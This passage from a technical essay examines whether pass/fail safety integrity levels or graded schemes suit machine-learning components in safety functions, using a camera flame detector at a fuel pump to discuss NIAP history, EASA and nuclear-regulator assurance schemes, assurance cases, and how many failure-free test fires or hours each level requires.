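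The pressure remains under such a rule too, but some of it moves to the scope of the claim. A vendor can declare that a separate directory server handles the passwords, and nobody then evaluates the authentication. Patel thinks each such step may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance. A supplier could do the same with the flame detector by excluding steam, then low sun, then dirty lenses, until it passes for conditions that hardly occur at the pump. NIAP now has a rule against one version of this. According to atsec's *understanding policy letter 12 core functionality*, the acceptance policy NIAP updated in February 2025 requires a profile to cover the main purpose for which the vendor markets the product.

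The 2012 plan created a further problem for new kinds of product, because countries would recognise certificates only up to EAL2 if no shared profile applied. Two countries objected to this limit, as did atsec (2012), which quoted a colleague's remark that vendors could fall outside the profiles simply because they had innovated. A year later, atsec (2013) knew of no shared profile that had been published or was close to publication. Some have since appeared, including one for network devices. A single pass mark requires enough people to agree on where to set it, and there is no such agreement yet for AI flame detectors.

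It is harder to say whether products became more secure. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. They also tested whether products with a higher EAL had fewer or milder flaws during the certificate's validity. On a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, the correlation was −0.02 with the number of flaws, which is practically nothing, and −0.28 with their average severity. They left out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to that database. The old grades therefore carried some information, but a buyer who took a higher level to mean fewer flaws was mistaken. The study did not compare graded with ungraded certification, and flaws are also found more often in products that many people examine.

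The lesson for SILs is therefore limited. NIAP changed both the form of the verdict and the tests behind it, and nobody has separated the effects of the two changes. The scales also differ, because an EAL described the depth of an examination and the applicant could often choose the level, while a SIL follows from the risk at a particular plant. The American complaints about generic scales and paperwork apply at least as well to the technique tables in IEC 61508, which are the same for a fuel pump and a metal press. The episode does support the argument that buyers need a claim they can compare. It also shows how much that claim depends on having a definite list to test against.

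### A model has no complete list to test against

Network security can be assessed with a checklist. If a vendor claims that a device supports twelve encryption methods, the evaluator tries each one and may find only nine. Patel doubts that this can work for a machine learning component, whose behaviour is a learned function. He finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should assert, or what the prescribed test would look like.

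The training data take the place of a specification, but the National Academies point out that these data are always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers have to assume that the model behaves sensibly between the examples, for instance that it also recognizes a flame halfway in size between two flames in the training data. This is hard to ensure for some algorithms.

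A defender of pass/fail can fairly reply that the assessor needs only a requirement on the function, not a description of a flame in pixels. For example, the system either meets or fails a requirement that the valve close within five seconds of a flame of a given size appearing within 20 metres of the camera, for each fuel on site. The IET guidance takes a related position. When AI methods leave a gap in showing compliance with conventional good practice, developers still have to provide a demonstration, using alternative safety arguments to fill the gap.

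The reply works for the requirement but less well for the test. Any set of test fires is a sample, and passing supports a verdict only if the model has not simply learned that sample. Patel advises vendors of network products to run the laboratory's published tests themselves before the laboratory does, which is harmless for those products and saves money. But if the maker of a flame detector did the same and then trained the model on whatever it had missed, the next test would not show much about new fires. This is one reason the National Academies want a separate team to gather the verification data. A pass/fail test for AI therefore needs pictures that the developer has never seen, and new ones for each version.

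### The same model can pass at one plant and fail at another

A model's failure rate also depends on where people use it. Suppose the flame detector misses one fire in 500 in clear air and one in 20 in steam. At a plant where steam surrounds the pump during 2% of fires, it misses about 0.3% of all fires, which is within the 0.5% limit before counting the controller and the valve. At a plant where steam is present during 10% of fires, the same detector misses about 0.68%, so it fails the assessment.

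Trained models are especially prone to this because they are biased towards common cases, so they make more errors when rare cases become common. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems that were trained at a university hospital and then used at hospitals with very different patients, such as military veterans.

One answer is that safety ratings have always been conditional, as with Reeve's temperature sensor, and that the flame detector could likewise have a pass for plants with little steam. But this condition is hard to check. The National Academies find that the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data vary in all the ways that will matter later. New things also turn up within the intended domain, such as a new type of lamp or a fuel with a different flame, and a pass can then go out of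 date even if everyone follows the manual.

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance under all operating conditions. They want developers to redesign these components so that verified accuracy holds throughout the domain. The verdict would still be pass/fail, but a pass would be harder to get because the detector would also have to pass in steam, and good results in clear air could no longer make up for bad ones there.

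A pass verdict that covers only one version also causes trouble when that version is improved. According to Patel, whenever a vendor fixes a security hole in a certified network device, the owner must choose between installing the fix, and so running an uncertified version, and keeping the certified version with its known hole. An owner faces the same choice when a supplier retrains the flame detector after it has missed a fire, because the new model is probably better but has not yet passed an assessment.

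### Predictable only over many cases

Safety arguments have traditionally relied on showing that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe in every function. Trained models fit this approach badly, a point raised in *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report advising the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. An image classifier might correctly identify a traffic light 80% of the time. Like the frozen flame detector, it always gives the same answer for the same picture, but the pictures vary, so its behaviour across many pictures looks random.

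The fact that an AI model will sometimes fail is a weaker objection to a pass/fail verdict than it first seems. A SIL limits the probability of failure, and assessors routinely pass valves that will fail now and then. If engineers can accept a valve that sticks on one demand in 200, a model that misses one fire in 200 is no worse in principle.

But the two figures come about differently. Valves stick one by one, for reasons such as wear and dirt, and a manufacturer can count the cases over thousands of units. The detector's misses are likely to cluster, because every copy will miss the same kind of fire. At a plant that has this kind of fire, the detector will fail repeatedly while the average across all plants still looks fine. A pass based on that average would be wrong for that plant, even though it would be correct for the manufacturer's fleet as a whole.

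Designers can reduce the problem by making the system respond cautiously when the model's confidence is low. The National Academies suggest that a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. The flame detector has a simpler option. It can close the valve and shut down the pump, which is safe but causes more needless shutdowns. This only helps with fires for which the model's confidence is low. If the model classifies a pale gas flame as sunlight with high confidence, the valve will stay open.

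### Accuracy per image is not a failure rate

People often make the statistical objection by comparing a model's accuracy with a SIL. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, make this comparison for railways in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They write that the typical target for AI models is 80–99% accuracy, which "falls short of the stringent tolerable hazard rates" of the SILs. At SIL 4, the railway rates go down to one dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours, or about 100,000 years.

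Accuracy can't be compared with a hazard rate. Accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly, while a hazard rate counts dangerous failures of the whole function per hour. Accuracy also mixes missed obstacles with false alarms, and it depends on how many pictures in the test set contain an obstacle. If only one picture in a million does, a model that never reports an obstacle is 99.9999% accurate.

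To get from one to the other, one first has to replace accuracy by the miss rate, the share of pictures with an obstacle in which the model fails to see it. Then one needs the number of pictures the camera takes of each obstacle, the rule by which the system combines them, and the extent to which the misses go together. Finally,

dangerous failures per hour = obstacles per hour × chance of missing an obstacle altogether.

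Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. Its camera takes ten pictures a second and has the obstacle in view for five seconds before the train must brake, so it takes 50 pictures of the obstacle. The model misses the obstacle in 5% of such pictures, and a single detection is enough to apply the brakes. The brakes and the electronics never fail. How often the train fails to brake in time then depends almost entirely on how the misses are distributed across encounters.

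| Pattern of misses | Chance of missing an obstacle altogether | Dangerous failures per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from picture to picture | 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻⁶⁸ | Far beyond SIL 4 |
| Mostly scattered, but one obstacle in 10,000 is never visible to the model | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Always the same for all 50 pictures | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Below SIL 1 |

The same 95% accuracy per picture is compatible with any level or none. The first row is unrealistic, because successive pictures of a grey rock in fog are very similar and a model that misses one will probably miss the next. The last row is too pessimistic for most obstacles. The actual figure has to be measured, and it cannot be determined from accuracy on a set of unrelated pictures.

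Because fires are rare, the conversion for the flame detector gives a PFD and needs no demand rate. The PFD depends on the chance that the model misses a fire in every picture until the fire has spread. A model that recognises flames in only 90% of pictures could easily be good enough if its misses are brief and scattered. A model that recognises them in 99% of pictures could still fail if the other 1% shows only fires from one clean-burning gas, because it would never detect those fires. Its PFD would then be about 0.01, twice the maximum allowed for the pump.

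Lefebvre Renard and colleagues may still be right that today's models are not ready for the highest railway safety integrity levels. Their better reason is that even high-performing models remain vulnerable to data unlike anything in their training. This is the case in the second row of the table, and an assessor would need to know how many kinds of obstacle the model cannot detect.

### Nobody has validated the lists of techniques

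The objections so far concern tests of a finished model, but IEC 61508 relies mainly on prescribed techniques to deal with systematic failures, and the report for ONR is critical of that foundation. British nuclear regulation requires the developer of safety software to show excellence in production, and someone independent to build confidence through separate checks of the product and the process. But little theory or detailed argument connects the result of a technique with the property that matters, such as how often the system fails. The experts who wrote the standards drew on the systems they had assessed, and the report asks what evidence would be sufficient for such a judgement. It describes the standards as lacking "explicit validation".

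This is an objection to the lists for all software, because an ordinary program also gets its failure rate only by convention. The report accepts that a recommendation can be good policy on average. For example, having several teams develop software in different ways tends to improve reliability across many systems, but whether it did so in a particular system, and by how much, needs a separate evaluation.

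This weakness is more serious for AI. When experts judged which techniques worked for conventional software, they could look back on many programs in service, but they have no comparable number of trained models in safety functions to examine. Nor can anyone derive an equivalent list for AI from the old lists, because the reasons behind them were rarely written down. Some conclude that assurance cases should replace the levels.

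This does little to support graded assessment. According to the report, the missing link makes "developing and justifying a graded approach particularly hard". A pass/fail rule for SIL 2 depends on one set of techniques being enough for one target, while a scale with several steps in between depends on each additional technique adding a known amount of reliability, for which there is even less evidence. If anything, the criticism favours verdicts based on the measured performance of the finished system, whether graded or pass/fail. The report recommends stating what each technique demonstrates and then finding a theory that connects this to a claimed PFD.

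### Hazards below the lowest level

A threshold also determines what people look at. In the car industry, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, and a table turns the three ratings into an ASIL. The mildest combinations are labelled QM (quality management) instead of getting an ASIL, which means that ordinary quality processes are enough and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) argue that many people wrongly take this label to mean harmless.

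They announce case studies but essentially work through one example. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and an AI perception system decides whether the car is on one. On a similar-looking road next to a motorway, the system wrongly decides that it is, and the driver accepts the car's offer and lets go of the wheel. The car then leaves its lane and hits something. They rate the severity at 2 out of 3, the exposure at 2 out of 4 and the controllability at 2 out of 3, which gives QM. An exposure rating one step higher would have given ASIL A. Their analysis also treats the event as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is allowed. This argument is weak because the car itself has just offered the feature.

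Because nothing in the car has broken, an analysis of malfunctions hardly applies. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever both severity and controllability are above zero, however rare the situation. The same event therefore needs further assessment under this standard, although it needed no safety measures under the other. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk is too high instead of assessing it, and they derive requirements from that assumption, for example that the system should make no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. They report no accident, and they don't show how often companies skip the second analysis.

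Even these requirements need the kind of conversion that the railway comparison lacks. The authors give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a target for the whole vehicle. At 100 km/h, one false classification every ten hours is one every 1,000 kilometres. To meet that target, no more than one false classification in a thousand may lead to an undesired event. Whether drivers catch the other 999 depends on how closely they watch the road with their hands off the wheel.

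The perception system in the example never reached an assessor who could have failed it, so the example doesn't show that pass/fail verdicts are wrong for components that get one. A graded scheme would have the same gap if its lowest grade had no requirements, and IEC 61508 has it wherever an owner claims less than SIL 1. A camera that only sends early warnings could escape assessment this way, even if staff come to assume that no warning means no danger.

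## What could a graded assessment measure, and who has proposed one?

Several groups have proposed ways to grade AI in safety functions. Some rate how demanding the AI's job is, while others rate how well people understand the model or how often it fails. Some researchers would instead drop levels for AI and argue each case on its own.

For a grade to be useful to the fuel pump's owner, two assessors who examine the same flame detector should give it the same grade, and detectors with higher grades should miss fewer fires. The owner also has to know what she may do with a detector in the middle of the scale, because the top and bottom grades amount to a pass and a fail.

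### Grading how hard the job is

The 2021 report for ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sketches a scale for how hard it is to assure an AI. The scale combines how critical the safety function is with how autonomous the AI is to give an "assurance challenge level" from 1 to 4, with 4 the hardest.

| Safety criticality | AI advises an operator | AI advises, and acts under supervision | AI acts alone for part of the task |
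|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An AI alarm that looks for faults in a reactor core is at level 3 because it is highly critical but only advisory. A self-driving exploratory rover is also at level 3 because it is fully autonomous but has low criticality. A fully autonomous protection system is at level 4.

The report labels the levels as illustrative and attaches no requirements to them. It proposes using them for planning, so that industry and the regulator could begin with simple, less critical systems and apply what they learn to harder ones. The report predicts that advisory systems will come first, partly because medicine and security already use them.

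It does not specify who would assign the level or how to measure criticality, which could be based on the function's safety class or on some mix of consequence and controllability. One assessor might therefore rate the fuel pump's SIL 2 function as medium, because SIL 2 is the second of four levels, while another might rate it as high, because a fire could kill someone. A camera that only warns an operator would then be at level 2 or level 3, depending on the rating. If the camera closes the valve itself, both assessors would arrive at level 4, but only because the scale has no higher level.

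Like a SIL, a challenge level describes what the job demands, not how well the component does it, so a higher level doesn't predict fewer failures. Two models for the same job get the same level even if one misses ten times as many fires. A component at level 2 or 3 needs a moderate amount of evidence, and someone still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough.

The same report proposes a separate scale for how well the people responsible for an AI product should understand it:

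- **Level 1:** They know how reliable the product is in its application, how it uses machine learning, and whether it keeps learning in service.
- **Level 2:** They know what the training data covered, so they can tell when the model is extrapolating, and they know in outline why it made a decision.
- **Level 3:** They can walk through past and hypothetical decisions in detail, and the product gives reasons that people can understand.

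According to the report, levels 1 and 2 were feasible in 2021, but level 3 was beyond most commercial products. The required level would depend on autonomy and criticality, but the report doesn't link it to the challenge levels.

The middle grade is useful here because an owner with a level 2 understanding of the flame detector knows, for instance, that the training pictures included no hydrogen flames, and can avoid using the camera around hydrogen. Assessors could also check that knowledge fairly consistently against the training records, though they might differ on what counts as knowing "in outline" why the model decided something. But understanding a model doesn't show that it is dependable, since a poor model with well-known gaps can miss more fires than a good one that nobody can explain.

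### Aviation rates authority and criticality separately

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has worked out a much more detailed scheme. Its concept paper of March 2024, which is guidance and not law, uses two scales. One is the assurance level, which reflects how critical an item is. The other is the AI level, which depends on how much of the decision people leave to the AI. EASA (2026) summarised the AI levels for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

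- **Level 0:** The AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** The AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** The AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** The AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The applicant chooses the AI level and has to justify the choice. A safety assessment provides the assurance level. Together, the two ratings determine which of a long list of objectives apply. Some objectives apply to every AI system from level 1 upwards, and others only to systems with more authority. Depending on the assurance level, meeting an objective is optional, required, or required with independent checking. One objective is to give a numerical bound on how well the model will generalise to new data. Another is to build in a monitor that checks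 whether the inputs are still within the declared limits, so the flame detector's monitor would have to recognise steam.

EASA will also accept AI only in less critical items at first. For aircraft, this excludes design assurance levels A and B. For air traffic software, it excludes levels 1 and 2 out of four, although EASA's table puts software level 2 in the same column as aircraft level C, which it accepts. EASA set this limit because experience is limited and some of the hardest objectives lack accepted methods. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

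The 2024 paper covers AI levels 1 and 2 and allows no reduction in assurance level for items in AI components. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next issue, which adds level 3, and took comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not be available where failure is catastrophic. A reduction like this could matter for a plant that has no flame detector, where even a camera that misses one fire in 50 would be a large improvement. However, it is difficult to demonstrate the benefit before the system has been in use.

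None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard on developing and certifying machine learning for aircraft and ground systems. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), still gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and a companion report on use cases as due in June 2027.

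Two assessors could disagree about the AI level too, especially between levels 2 and 3. If the camera closes the valve within five seconds and an operator has an override button, the system is formally at level 2. In practice it is closer to level 3, because nobody can check a picture and overrule the camera in that time. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

There is also no evidence yet that components which meet more of the objectives fail less often. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, has its own list of objectives for autonomous systems, which developers can also tailor to criticality. The club acknowledges that these objectives have a much stronger basis in theory than in practice, even though several projects have applied them (SCSC, 2022).

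In aviation, a middle rating affects whether AI is allowed. An aircraft item at level C may contain AI if it meets its objectives, while one at level B may not for now. But the permission depends on how critical the job is, and a model that meets most of its objectives doesn't qualify for part of the job. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, worries that people will read too much into the AI levels. It told Halldale it would caution against any framework that could be interpreted as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

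### Where the two schemes disagree about the flame detector

The nuclear and aviation schemes can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a missed fire at a fuel pump where people work rates as high in the nuclear grid and level B on aviation's scale, while a missed fire at a pump alone behind a fence rates as low and level D. At each pump, the camera could either warn an operator, who then closes the valve, or close the valve itself with nobody watching.

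| Pump and use of the camera | Assurance challenge level | EASA's AI level | EASA's ceiling on criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed pump, camera warns an operator | 3 | 1 | Excluded at first |
| Staffed pump, camera closes the valve | 4 | 3 | Excluded at first |
| Remote pump, camera warns an operator | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| Remote pump, camera closes the valve | 3 | 3 | Allowed, but the guidance for AI level 3 is a draft |

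In the nuclear scheme, the warning camera at the staffed pump and the automatic camera at the remote pump are equally hard to assure. EASA's ceiling rules out the warning camera but could allow the automatic one once the guidance for it is final. The results differ because low autonomy can offset high criticality in the nuclear grid, whereas EASA treats the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality and notes that even a purely assisting system can be safety-critical.

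EASA's view fits missed fires better, because an operator who relies on the camera's warnings will miss the same fires as the camera. The nuclear grid's more lenient treatment of advisory systems makes more sense for false alarms, because an operator can look at the picture, see a welder's torch and leave the pump running. It also makes sense if the operator has another way of noticing a fire, such as a heat sensor.

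### A failure rate for the model

A third approach would grade the component itself. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, has an application rule for autonomous and cognitive systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61. The rule's first part, *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems* (2021), models its life cycle on IEC 61508. The rule has a scale of trustworthiness performance levels, accompanied by a proposed failure rate for AI.

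Trustworthiness here includes security, usability and ethics as well as safety. A flame detector can be very hard to hack and still miss gas fires, so a single level for everything would be of little use to the pump's owner. According to the Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, developers have to keep the requirements for each attribute traceable. People still have to specify what an AI component should do, even if it can learn how to do it. Separately, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* derives trust classes from scored indicators and combines the scores within each of five values. Reliability is the only one that has much to do with whether the valve closes; the others are transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness.

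A failure rate is more useful for the flame detector, because engineers can add it to the failure rates of the other parts. Braband and Schäbe similarly count the AI's errors towards the function's allowance for random failures, which requires the AI's behaviour to be statistically predictable.

At the fuel pump, the whole function may fail on at most 0.5% of fires. Suppose the camera's electronics and the controller account for 0.1% and the valve for 0.2%, which leaves 0.2% for the model. The model barely meets this in clear air, but at the plant with steam during 2% of fires it misses about 0.3%, which raises the total to 0.6%. The owner can test the valve every six months instead of every year, which roughly halves the valve's share to 0.1% and brings the total to just under 0.5%. At the plant with more steam, the model alone exceeds the limit, so improving the valve cannot bring the whole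 function within it.

The owner can therefore use a middling figure to work out how good everything else has to be. Detectors with a better figure miss fewer fires, as long as the test fires resemble the real ones. Assessors will get the same figure if they use the same test fires and the same rule for what counts as a miss, but they may get very different figures if they choose their own fires.

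For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe would require 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for a single unit. They concede that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice. Even with a low failure rate, the developer would still have to follow the standard's rules against design faults.

### Arguing each case instead

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, reject level-based tables for AI. They work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, and report on ExamAI, a project on testing and auditing AI. They consider extending IEC 61508 with new tables that list AI techniques for each SIL. At a given SIL, they argue, these techniques should be as effective as the existing ones are for ordinary software, but the standards don't specify how effective the existing ones are, so there is no target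 to match.

They add that models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand cases, while a SIL 4 function may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. This comparison has the same weakness as the railway one, because a misclassified picture is not by itself a failed demand.

The proposed assurance case has a common structure that developers adapt to each system. Developers first show that they have avoided learned models as far as reasonably practicable, and then that they have limited the consequences of failures in any model they do use, for example with plausibility checks. They argue that the model is sufficiently safe only after these two steps. For that argument, they must claim both that they have reduced the model's dangerous failures as far as reasonably practicable and that the remaining probability of failure meets a target.

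The flame detector might fail at the first step, since conventional infrared flame detectors exist. The report for ONR similarly calls for a safety case to explain why a simpler system without AI could not do the job. The pump's owner would need a good reason to use the camera, such as pipework that an infrared detector can't cover. If the case passes that step, the numerical target reappears in the last claim. Adler and Klaes would therefore drop the link between the SIL and a list of techniques but keep a required failure probability.

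Their cases are modular. A supplier guarantees a property of a component under stated assumptions, and the manufacturer of the whole system has to show that these assumptions hold. For example, an infrared camera that detects workers depends on their clothes letting enough heat through, so the operating company may have to restrict what they wear. The engineer who assembles a system can build on the supplier's guarantee, much as on a pass for a stated task.

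The project discussed the proposal at a workshop with people from industry, German accident insurers, and safety and standards bodies. The main difficulty they raised was that different auditors should reach the same result but have no objective criteria for accepting a case. Existing frameworks describe how to examine an argument, but not how to decide when it is good enough. Companies worried about showing their arguments to suppliers and customers, and few people know both safety engineering and data science. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper because it requires less reasoning. The project recommended trying the approach in experimental spaces, supporting the work on standards, and bringing the safety and AI communities closer together.

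There is little evidence on whether better-argued cases lead to fewer failures. Adler and Klaes propose attaching performance indicators to the claims in a case and checking them once the system is in service. If a plant needs its fire detector less than once a year, counting missed fires would take far too long. The owner could instead record how often steam blocks the camera's view, or light a small test flame every month and see whether the camera reacts.

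### An assurance case also ends in a yes or no

A research group at the University of York has worked out in more detail how to build such a case. Their method, AMLAS, first appeared as guidance and then, in 2025, in a journal. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the scope of the safety claim.
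2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Assure the data.
4. Assure the training.
5. Verify the model on data it has not seen.
6. Assure its integration into the operational system.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and developers fill it in as they build the model. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, like the flame detector. Paterson and colleagues report uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

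*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) does not produce a grade. It starts from the claim that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment, which is either true or false. The acceptable risk comes from outside the method, for example from an existing system, a standard or the views of experts and users. The completed case then supports a yes-or-no decision about deployment, such as whether the pump's owner puts the camera in charge of the valve.

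An assurance case can still show degrees within its argument, because its templates record how far the evidence supports each claim and which assumptions and uncertainties remain. Researchers have tried to combine these judgements into a single confidence figure for the whole case, but Adler and Klaes cite a review that found no plausible justification for relying on these techniques when deciding which critical systems to deploy. A figure such as 80% confidence is therefore not usable as a grade between pass and fail.

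The report for ONR describes a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. Its users look for reasons why a claim might be false, and they accept evidence only if it helps to distinguish the claim from its opposite. A thousand pictures of large, bright fires would add little to the flame detector's case, because a poor model would recognise them too. The assessor would learn much more from pictures of small, pale flames in sunlight.

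If the evidence is good for clear air but not for steam, developers can narrow the claim to clear air. The model then passes for a smaller job, and the owner has to provide another protection for steam. Developers can also collect more pictures of fires in steam and retrain the model. Hawkins and colleagues also allow them to reconsider the model's requirements. This may be right if a requirement was badly chosen, for example if it called for detection in every picture when one detection within five seconds is enough. But a developer under pressure could relax a requirement just because the model fails to meet it. The pump's limit of one missed fire in 200 comes from the owner's tolerable risk, so any new requirement for the model must still keep the pump within that limit.

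## How much evidence does each level take, and can partial evidence count?

The owner of the fuel pump can tolerate one missed fire in 200. An assessor can check whether the camera meets that limit by lighting test fires and counting the misses. How many fires she needs depends on the limit, how sure she wants to be, and what she already knows about the model.

### Counting fires without a miss

Every fire that calls on the detector is a demand. If the detector misses a share p of all fires, it catches any one fire with probability 1 − p, and n fires in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants n to be so large that a detector at the limit would rarely catch them all. For a confidence C, she sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

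n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose a remote pump needs only a SIL 1 function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 59 fires without a miss, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) is 58.4. The original pump's limit of 0.005 takes 598. Real fires break out there once every 20 years, and waiting for that many would take about 12,000 years, so the tests have to use staged fires. If the controller and the valve use up 0.003 of the limit and leave 0.002 for the model, the number of fires needed rises to 1,497.

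The same formula gives the number of fires for the upper end of each SIL band.

| Level | PFD limit | Fires without a miss, 95% confidence | Fires without a miss, 99% confidence | Time for 95% at ten fires a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 3 days |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1 month |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10 months |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 years |

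For small limits, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. 95% confidence means that a detector at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It does not mean that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Many good detectors fail such a test. A detector that misses one fire in 400, half the rate the pump allows, has only a 22% chance of catching all 598. To have a 74% chance, it must miss no more than one in 2,000. A supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a detector with about a tenth of the allowed miss rate.

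If the detector for the remote pump misses one of its 59 fires, the assessor's confidence in the limit of 0.05 falls from 95% to 80%. At 95% confidence she can claim only a PFD of about 0.08, which is still within SIL 1 but not enough for that pump. A test that allows one miss needs 93 fires instead of 59 for the limit of 0.05, and 947 instead of 598 for the limit of 0.005. She has to choose whether to allow a miss before she starts. If she extends a 59-fire test to 93 only because she has seen a miss, a detector with a PFD of exactly 0.05 passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

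### When the count is valid

The formula assumes that the test fires resemble the real ones, that each fire is a separate trial and that the detector stays the same. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires the inputs in future use to have the same distribution as the inputs in the record, not just a similar one. A detector that always works in clear air and never in steam would catch all 598 test fires if they were all in clear air. If steam surrounds the pump in 10% of real fires, about 60 of the test fires need steam too.

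Relevant conditions can be hard to guess. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A camera might likewise depend on the colour of the wall behind the pump, which nobody would think to vary.

The tests are not independent if the testers light the same burner 598 times in one afternoon. The model receives nearly the same image each time, so the result counts as far fewer than 598 independent demands. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 analysis, shows that when a cautious assessor suspects dependence and has weak prior evidence, her confidence can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate, because a system that is not quite good enough could also have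 produced them.

Someone must also notice every failure and record what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study classifiers that raise an alarm in dangerous driving situations. They find that error logs that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. It may also be hard to establish afterwards whether a component was right to intervene, because the intervention changes what happens next. If the flame detector closes the valve on a small flame and the flame goes out, an investigator may find no sign of a fire.

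### Hours instead of demands

For a function in continuous use, the assessor counts hours of operation without a dangerous failure. If the dangerous failure rate is λ, the probability of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. Showing at this level that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper end of the SIL 1 band, therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years for a single unit.

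For a claim based on past use, Braband and Schäbe require at least 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. They credit these figures to a 2018 handbook chapter they wrote with a colleague. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) had put the SIL 1 minimum at 300,000 hours, a tenth of the later figure.

The difference comes from which end of the band one uses. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, the table in IEC 61508-7 uses the strict end. It requires 30 million hours for SIL 2, which is 3 divided by 10⁻⁷, although the band extends up to 10⁻⁶.

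| Level | Hours at the lenient end of the band | Hours at the strict end | Hours in Braband and Schäbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | |
| SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

The 2020 paper's SIL 1 figure matches the strict end, and its SIL 4 figure matches the lenient end. The two figures cannot come from one rule, because going up three levels should multiply the hours by 1,000, but they differ by a factor of only 100. They therefore don't form a consistent scale, probably because the paper mixes the two conventions.

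Analog Devices gives two reasons for using the strict end of the SIL band. Engineers who find the SIL with a risk graph know only the band, not the exact requirement. A component is also only part of a function, so it should use up only a fraction of the permitted failures, say 10%. But an owner who has calculated the exact requirement can argue for testing against it. For the SIL 2 function at the fuel pump, the detector must be tested on 299 fires at the lenient end, 598 at the calculated limit and 2,995 at the strict end. Two assessors who both work at 95% confidence could therefore differ by a factor of ten in how many fires they require for the same detector.

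Observed failures raise the number of hours needed, much as they raise the number of fires needed. The factor of 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. Some engineers reject this arithmetic for design faults and want the developer to fix the cause and restart the count from zero. Analog Devices is sceptical, partly because it is often hard to tell from a field report whether a failure was systematic. Car makers can use a factor of only 1.2 because their rules for service history accept 70% confidence.

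### Giving the AI a share of the failure budget

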